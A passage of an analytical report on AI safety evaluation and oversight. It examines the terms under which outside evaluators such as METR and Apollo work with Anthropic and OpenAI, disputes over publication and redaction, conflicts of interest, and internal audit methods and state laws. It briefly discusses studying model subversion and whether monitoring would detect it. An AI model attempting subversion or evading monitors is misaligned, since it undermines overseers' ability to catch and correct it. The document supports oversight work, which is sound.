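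Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. Its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires an evaluation organisation to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. The organisation's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluation organisation with money from his father, who has invested in the same company. While he is evaluating the company's model, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

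The example is deliberately absurd, and a loophole doesn't prove that anyone has used it. These gaps don't establish Bak-Coleman's claim that existing evaluations are clearly captured. Still, most of the gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could ask evaluators to list every job, consulting contract and offer from the past two years, and to report any new offer within a day. A complete ban on former employees would be harder to justify, because many of the people who know how a company trains its models learned it by working there.

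Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. This is his strongest point, since METR and Redwood acknowledged feeling much the same pressure in August.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published on October 14, is mainly about what evaluators should look for, while the letter is mainly about the terms on which they should work. METR proposed that evaluators examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misbehaviour. They would also assess whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Ideally, evaluators would have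 the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

### The dispute over publication

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5, more than three weeks after the pledges. One of them said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by October 8.

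Both companies disputed parts of the report. Anthropic said the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on their reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

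Anonymous sources are the only basis for the accounts of what either company demanded on October 5. But Anthropic confirmed that some evaluators need its approval to publish, and Reuters saw a contract with language that AI companies already use with some evaluators. That language can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the company hasn't announced, the company can veto publication of almost any new finding, even if it never asked for a veto.

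A pilot at OpenAI that summer had weaker publication terms than the standard practice it described. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and OpenAI's devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

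The public summary came out on October 22, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI needed some of that time to fix the weaknesses before attackers could read about them. But a company that controls the timing can also delay a report until no one uses the model it describes. A contract could set a deadline of, say, 60 days and let the company extend it only for a named weakness it is still fixing.

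METR had already found a useful way to deal with redactions at Anthropic. In its review of the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to the unredacted text and judged Anthropic's cuts against four criteria, beginning with their scope. Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but they could rely on the judgment of an outside evaluator that had read them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

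On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the third have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

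METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the system. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was in the first tier and reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A company has good reason to check text about such weapons before publication, but a general right of approval also lets it block findings that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

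OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem* had described outside assessments of the company's claims, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, agreed to assess four such claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, reports that Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

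If monitoring catches only 30% of attempts at subversion, three attempts would all go unnoticed about a third of the time, so a clean record would be weak evidence that there were none. Apollo therefore has to test whether OpenAI could detect subversion before it can say much about whether any took place.

The other assignments differ a lot. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to technical help than to oversight.

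| Term | Anthropic with METR, October 2026 | OpenAI with four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate task for each: subversion (Apollo), one training run (METR), alignment tests (Transluce), debugging (Goodfire) |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, according to the task; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
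| Information withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material and, as a rule, model architecture | From Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff for Apollo and approves them in advance for Transluce |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
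| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute a cut publicly | Apollo can explain how a cut affects its conclusions; OpenAI can't ask for one just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule for interviews. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and it makes the company answerable for whatever it confirms. But it also gives the engineer's account less weight when nobody kept a record, which may be when an evaluator needs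 it most.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's short list of exclusions includes the architecture, or basic design, of its models, because evaluators may also work for other companies. If a new design let a model reason in a form that people can't read, METR would need to know about it to judge whether monitoring still worked. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. METR therefore can't ask for a detail until it learns that the detail matters, so it would help if Anthropic at least told METR when an architecture changes.

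### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Critics accuse OpenAI of falling short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. thezvi welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of assessors, but objected that the pilots were short and restricted whom the assessors could talk to. He also pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones added that OpenAI could approve individual members of the research teams in many cases. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read the magazine's conclusions carefully, but the terms it quotes come from the companies and assessors.

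OpenAI's own words support much of the charge. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it said that assessors would receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. It also conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but a clean result would not show whether the other runs had problems. Choosing the largest run was still sensible, because new problems are likely to appear there.

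OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and linked them to the White House accord it had signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier promise. It had preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover its monitoring, and planned to bring Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then have broader access and also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. If those plans go ahead, the pilots may be a slow start on Altman's promise, but as of November OpenAI had not fulfilled it.

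Its arrangement does have two advantages over Anthropic's. It involves several organisations with different skills, as the evaluators' letter recommends, while only METR has full access at Anthropic. Readers also know in advance, from Apollo's four claims, what its reports should address. With a broad assignment like METR's at Anthropic, it can be hard to tell whether the evaluators checked something and found nothing or never checked it.

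METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR affirmed that the risk was low but questioned the report's methodology, which is some evidence that it is willing to criticise the company. But we can't learn much from these reviews about what employee-like access adds, because METR had already been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year, and the first review appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement.

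### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators with permission to interview staff learn little if the staff are afraid to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

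Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. The dismissals and the company's stated reason for them are established, but its real motive is not. The extent of the fear is also not established, since Balesni was relaying what some colleagues had told him.

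Both explanations could be partly true. A researcher who tells an evaluator about an unreleased model may be both breaking a confidentiality policy and helping the evaluation. Without a rule for which takes priority, a cautious employee will say nothing. The agreement with the evaluator should list what staff may tell her without asking anyone, and name a person who will settle doubtful cases within a day. It should also bar the company from punishing anyone for an honest answer within those limits.

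Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Employees will probably pay more attention to what happens to the first person who tells METR something embarrassing than to this encouragement.

All three dismissed researchers later criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements to their access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. He is not a neutral witness, but the published terms support his main point, because each assessor separately negotiated a list of what it could see.

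### Who pays, and what else they sell

The most familiar threat to an outside evaluator's independence is a fee from the company she evaluates. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research showing that such incentives systematically biased financial auditors' findings in management's favour. The factory auditors studied by Short and colleagues showed the same tendency.

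Andersen's consulting work illustrates why a modest audit fee may not be the biggest problem. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million from assessing a company's models, and her employer earns $50 million from selling that company's products. She could afford to lose the assessment fee, but her employer would be very reluctant to lose the sales revenue.

Critics have raised this objection to Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this arrangement is hard to reconcile with the evaluators' letter, which rules out other significant commercial business. It is also hard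 to reconcile with one of the four Anthropic requirements listed by Clubic, that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

Anthropic acknowledged that standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting were not yet settled. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are "critical" because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Neither statement answers the objection about the joint business. Nobody has produced evidence that Faculty softened a finding, and in October Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic could use Faculty as a contractor that helps it find faults, and leave the public verdict to an organisation that sells nothing with Anthropic.

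OpenAI's choice of Goodfire may also involve a conflict of interest. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the lab for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests independence, but a lab that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. This conflict would matter more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work as proof that a model was safe than it does while Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's researchers.

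METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, and said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that much money, it can risk losing a company's goodwill. But companies give it free access and tokens, the units of text that AI providers usually charge for, and METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could hurt METR by withdrawing them, though far less than it could hurt a paid evaluator by cancelling its contract.

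Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires and their foundations tie the Forum's members to the AI industry. A donor with a large stake in one AI company might want lenient reports on it and harsh ones on its rivals, and the evaluator's staff might guess this without being told. An evaluator could reduce the danger by publishing its donors' known stakes or by capping each donor's share of its budget at, say, a tenth.

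The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an outside body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. Companies could pay into a common fund, and the clearinghouse would choose and pay the evaluator. An evaluator would no longer lose the next fee by writing a harsh report. Companies could also no longer pick evaluators known for being agreeable, a practice that can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest.

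Paying evaluation organisations from a common fund would work about as well with five of them as with fifty, but choosing between them at random would work less well with so few. Suppose six organisations are able to assess an advanced model. If two have donors with large stakes in the company, one is embedded at a rival and one assessed the same company last year, only two are left. The company would have a good idea who might be chosen, and both candidates would expect to deal with it again soon. The clearinghouse could also pay one organisation to repeat part of another's work, but in such a small field the two would probably know each other and might hesitate to embarrass a colleague who will be checking them next year.

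### Working for rivals

The companies' fear of leaks could shrink the field further. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, and having employees watch the evaluators as they work. The fear has some basis, as METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

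The public would lose a good deal if evaluators were banned from working for rival companies. METR has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it can notice when one company treats as normal something the other has already found dangerous. If METR could work with only one of them, it would lose that comparison. It would also depend on a single company for all its inside access, which would increase the pressure to write a lenient report.

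It is better to separate the people than the organisations. Anthropic's agreement keeps the embedded METR team's work hidden from the rest of METR, even from researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The team therefore can't get its colleagues' advice on anything confidential. This approach also requires enough qualified staff for two separate teams, which METR probably has but a smaller evaluator may not.

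An escort is a reasonable precaution when an evaluator is reading valuable code, but staff are unlikely to criticise their managers in front of an escort, so the evaluator should be able to interview staff alone. The company can protect secrets that come up in these interviews by checking the draft report for them, provided it has agreed in advance what counts as a secret.

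## Checking whether the arrangement works

A company can have good reporting lines, firewalls and meeting rules on paper while people routinely work around them. Someone other than the oversight function has to test whether the arrangement works, because the function would otherwise be judging itself. Internal auditors who report to the board are the obvious choice, and a company without any could hire outsiders. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) offers them little help, because it surveys unsolved problems from planning to mitigation but leaves out monitoring, review and reporting to keep the list manageable.

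The auditors can begin with the company's records, which don't depend on anyone's candour, and then talk to the staff.

### Matching records of use against approvals

The auditors first need a list of every model the company trained, used or released in the past year, and they should build it from records that the developers don't control. The system that assigns jobs to the company's chips has a record of every large training run. The servers that answer users' requests can record which version of a model gave each answer. The auditors then check whether each entry has a matching approval.

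It is safer for auditors to identify a model by a short code calculated from the file that contains its weights than by its name, since a team may call three versions "the October model". The code changes if anyone alters the file, so the code in the approval should match the one in the server's records. The auditors also compare dates. If an executive signed the approval on Tuesday but the model went into use the previous Friday, the developers bypassed the gate.

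If an approval matches nothing on the list, the company usually cancelled the launch, but the model may instead be running somewhere the auditors haven't looked.

This test can miss a lot if the list is too narrow. Auditors who checked only OpenAI's servers could have missed Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which ran on Bing. Auditors who looked only at training runs and weights would have missed the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, because editing a prompt affects neither. Auditors therefore also need the log of prompt changes and records from any partner that runs the company's models. Even a complete match shows only that somebody approved each model, perhaps without reading the test results.

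### Sampling past releases

The auditors judge the quality of the approvals by reading the files for a random sample of past releases. For each release, they check that the overseers received all the results, tested the version that users got, and had an answer to every objection before the launch. A company with only five big launches a year should have all five checked, but it can sample smaller releases, such as software updates and new permissions for internal use.

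Suppose the auditors pick 59 releases at random and find that all of them passed the gate properly. If 5% of the company's releases had bypassed the gate, the chance of picking 59 with no bypasses would have been 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the bypass rate is below about 5%. If they had found one bypass among the 59, they could say only that the rate was below about 8%. To show that it was below 1%, they would need 299 releases with no bypasses.

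A rate just below 5% could still mean nearly 50 bypasses in a year with 1,000 releases. The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every bypass in the sample. If they recognise only 70%, a clean sample of 59 shows only that the rate is below about 7%.

The result applies only to recorded releases. Suppose the company has 900 of them and another 100 that developers never submitted. At least 10% of all its releases bypassed the gate, but a sample drawn from the 900 could contain no bypasses. The auditors should therefore match the records and treat every unapproved release they find as a known bypass before they start sampling.

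### Interviewing staff and repeating tests

Some bypasses leave no record, but people who saw them may remember them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that auditors need interviews, walkthroughs, incident records and similar evidence to find where practice differs from the written procedure.

The auditors should hold private interviews with randomly selected developers and overseers, and with some people who have recently left. Selecting current staff at random means that an invitation doesn't suggest a complaint. The auditors should ask about events rather than opinions. For example, they should ask "When did you last see work start before its approval?" rather than "Do you feel able to object?", because the answer may include a date and a project they can check.

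A lack of complaints is hard to interpret, because an employee who has seen nothing wrong and one who is afraid of losing her job may both report nothing. After the dismissals at OpenAI, some people in the industry may well be afraid.

Auditors can check whether the overseers have softened their judgements by asking another specialist to repeat some of the overseers' tests without seeing the original verdicts. The sample should include findings the overseers called minor and tests the model passed, because softened verdicts would be among these. Repeating the tests requires the company to have kept the version of the model that was originally tested, along with its safeguards and settings.

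Small differences between the two sets of results mean little. If a model fails 12 of 400 prompts the first time and 17 the second, chance could easily explain the difference. It would be more worrying if the overseers had called ten findings minor and the second specialist considered eight of them serious.

Repeating a test can't reveal a fault that the test doesn't cover, so the auditors could also submit a model that engineers have trained to misbehave in a particular way. The auditors would then know what the overseers ought to find. But overseers who suspect a test may work harder than usual, so a good result could overstate how well they usually perform.

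### Rehearsing an urgent objection

A company can test its emergency procedure by having an analyst report an invented danger at an inconvenient time, such as a Friday evening. The auditors time each step until somebody stops the job and a director hears about it. They should choose a job that the company can restart with little loss, and tell one senior person in advance in case the rehearsal gets out of hand.

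Suppose the analyst reaches the person on duty within ten minutes but then waits two hours for a vice president's permission to stop the job. He then tries to call a director, but the number is out of date. The company could fix both problems within days.

A rehearsal can't show whether the chief executive would let the overseers stop an important launch, because nothing important is at stake. The auditors can learn that only from real disputes. If there haven't been any, they should tell the board that nobody knows whether the overseers could stop a launch the chief executive wanted.

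### Estimating the bypasses that nobody found

When two separate sources report bypasses, the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

In another invented example, an audit finds 12 bypasses and staff report 10, with 4 on both lists. The staff reported 4 of the audit's 12, or one third. If they also reported one third of all bypasses, their 10 reports are one third of the total, which is therefore 30. The general formula is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 ÷ 4. The company knows about 18 different bypasses (12 + 10 − 4), so an estimated 12 remain unknown.

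The estimate assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a bypass's chance of being on the other. This assumption often fails because staff tip off the auditors. Suppose the auditors found 2 of the 4 shared cases only because staff had already reported them. Without those tips, the audit would have found 10 bypasses, of which 2 were also in the staff reports, and the estimate would be 10 × 10 ÷ 2, or 50. Conspicuous bypasses also make the estimate too low, because both channels tend to catch them, which increases the overlap.

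The estimate can also be too high. If the auditors skip projects that staff have already complained about, the overlap will be too small. With numbers like these, a single case can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of 3 would give a total of 40, and an overlap of 5 would give 24.

Both channels may miss some bypasses. If two executives agree by phone to ignore a test result, there may be no record for the auditors and no witness to report it. There could be another 30 bypasses like that without any change to the lists, so it is safer to treat 30 as a reason to keep looking than to report it to the board as the true number.

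### Indicators to watch between audits

A board that waits for the annual audit may learn of a problem months late, so it also needs a few monthly figures. All of them can look good even when the arrangement is not working.

| Indicator | Reassuring reading | How it can mislead | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections per release | Few, because the models are safe | Captured or frightened reviewers also object less | Verdicts from repeated tests |
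| Override rate, the share of objections that executives overrule | Low, because executives listen | Overseers may raise only the objections they expect to win | Objections in early drafts that later disappeared |
| Notice given before release | Long, so overseers had time to test | Developers may have changed the model after submitting it | The date the overseers received the final version |
| Findings by reviewer tenure | Long-serving reviewers find as much as new ones | New reviewers may have copied their colleagues' standards | Separate reviews of the same model by both |
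| Time from discovery to the board | Short, because warnings travel quickly | It leaves out warnings that never arrived | The overseers' own list of serious findings |

The override rate may fall because overseers have stopped raising objections they expect to lose, so the board should look at the number of objections and the number overruled as well as the rate. For example, if executives overruled 10 of 40 objections last year and 1 of 10 this year, the rate fell from 25% to 10%, but overseers also raised 30 fewer objections.

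Averages can be just as misleading. If four serious findings reached the board after 2, 3, 3 and 4 days and a fifth never did, the average delay of 3 days leaves out the finding the directors most need to know about.

Comparing reviewers by tenure is useful only if the team or the difference is large. Short and colleagues needed thousands of factory audits to measure a 4% difference, and a company with six reviewers would never notice one that small. But if its newcomers find twice as many serious faults as its veterans in similar models, the company should find out why.

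These figures become less reliable if someone's bonus depends on them. For example, a manager who has to give the overseers 20 days' notice can send them an unfinished model on the first day and the finished one on the nineteenth.

### Planning internal audits

Gomez and colleagues, of the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact in London, describe how an AI company could organise internal audits. The head of audit ranks the company's risks, identifies the controls meant to contain them, and proposes a plan for the board to approve. The company has to decide what each audit covers, who does it, how often it happens, and what the auditors can see.

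An audit can cover the model itself, the systems around it, or the way people make decisions about it. Auditing a model might mean checking that its filters still block dangerous answers when users try to trick them. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it can delay a launch, it needs scarce specialists, and its results go out of date as people invent new tricks. An audit of the surrounding systems covers things like access controls, monitoring and incident response.

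An audit of decision-making is the cheapest kind of audit, and its results stay valid longest because companies seldom change who decides what. But auditors may give too much weight to good paperwork. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written incident procedures in 2017 but left known security flaws unrepaired until attackers used them.

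Their sample plan sets aside 100 days to audit tests of a model's hacking ability, 100 for its safety filters and 80 for incident response. It doesn't include an audit of deployment decisions, although they list those elsewhere as something to audit. A company mainly worried about bypass should do that audit early.

A company's own auditors know its systems and can keep its secrets in-house, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm can start quickly and has experience from other clients, but it needs access to sensitive data and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary. A company can change the arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, had a fully outsourced audit department in 2018 and a largely internal one by 2024.

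Most industries audit their riskiest activities about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. Auditing everything every quarter would exhaust the staff who answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues suggest saving quarterly audits for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident, and using quick reviews when something unexpected happens. These reviews would take six to eight weeks, which could be half the time between two releases.

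Software can do some of the checking continuously. For example, a program could check every night that the models in use match the approvals, without taking up anyone's time. Somebody would still have to check the program, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the need for checks on checks could go on forever.

Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company is supposed to work, and written procedures show how each control should operate. To learn whether the controls do operate that way, auditors need interviews and incident records, and often technical evidence such as logs and test results. If the company refuses access to something important, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

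In one hypothetical audit finding, a company deleted the logs of an incident, under its normal retention rules, before anyone could investigate. The recommended fix includes keeping flagged conversations for a set period, such as 90 days. That may be enough for an investigation that starts promptly, but auditors who visit once a year need the main records of use and approval to be kept for considerably longer than a year.

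No one has tested the whole plan at an AI company. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on these companies covered governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. Their comparisons of the options are judgements based largely on other industries. The plan is a reasonable place to start, but a company that adopts it should count the bypasses its auditors find.

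### What the rules require

Most of the legal rules on independence concern outside auditors, and leave a company considerable freedom in arranging its own oversight.

| Rule | Date and status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, commitment 8 | Published in July 2025, for companies that sign it | Someone responsible for assessing the company's handling of severe risks, with the results going to the board or its equivalent |
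| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework that the company follows; no annual independent audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | An annual audit by an independent outsider |
| California SB 813 | In force from January 1, 2027; state criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Nothing from developers; the state will approve qualified verifiers whom they may choose to hire |
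| California AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 | Independence from the company under audit, for anyone who audits compliance with state law |

According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU Code lets each company decide whether the people who assess its risk processes are employees or outsiders. By contrast, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. But the NIST framework is voluntary, as is the White House accord that OpenAI signed in September 2026.

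Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits. Neither California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) nor New York's RAISE Act requires them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, but the audit requirement takes effect later, which gives companies time to prepare, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

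The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, covers companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The company and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, although the company can make her read it on site without taking notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it.

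The report has to assess the company's internal controls, including how the company empowers the senior staff responsible for them. This is the closest the bill comes to addressing the independence of internal overseers. A good auditor could use the requirement to ask whether the head of risk has ever stopped a launch, though a lenient one could accept a job description as enough evidence.

The same version requires an anonymous channel for staff who assess or manage serious risks. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation. Every quarter, the company shares the reports with its officers and directors, but not with anyone accused in them. This would make it harder for a manager to suppress a warning, but a quarterly report may reach directors too late if the launch is a week away.

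A company that breaks its own safety framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so the fine alone won't deter many companies from bypassing their frameworks. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less in them. If they weaken a promise, they have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days, which would at least make it harder to drop a commitment as quietly as Anthropic dropped its promise about ASL-4.

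California has concentrated on the auditors. Senator McNerney wrote SB 813, which his office describes as a voluntary framework. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will consider whether an auditor has the necessary expertise and is free from control by the company it assesses. The company can pay the auditor a normal market fee, but the fee can't depend on the verdict. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the state's standards will count as relevant evidence but won't settle the case.

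AB 1405 has the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't evaluate a control that they helped design or operate. Nobody may work on an audit if they had significant responsibility for its subject at the company in the past 12 months, and auditors can't look for a job there during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, they could start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

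The two states also use different words for business ties. California's AB 1405 covers any financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, while the Illinois bill bars a "financial interest" without defining the term. An arrangement like Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture looks more likely to fail the California test than the Illinois one, although no court has interpreted either.

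AB 1405 also requires auditors to list anything in the audit's scope that they didn't assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, so it probably doesn't cover a company's own audit department. But the department could easily add such a list to its reports, so that the directors would know which parts of the oversight arrangement nobody has tested.
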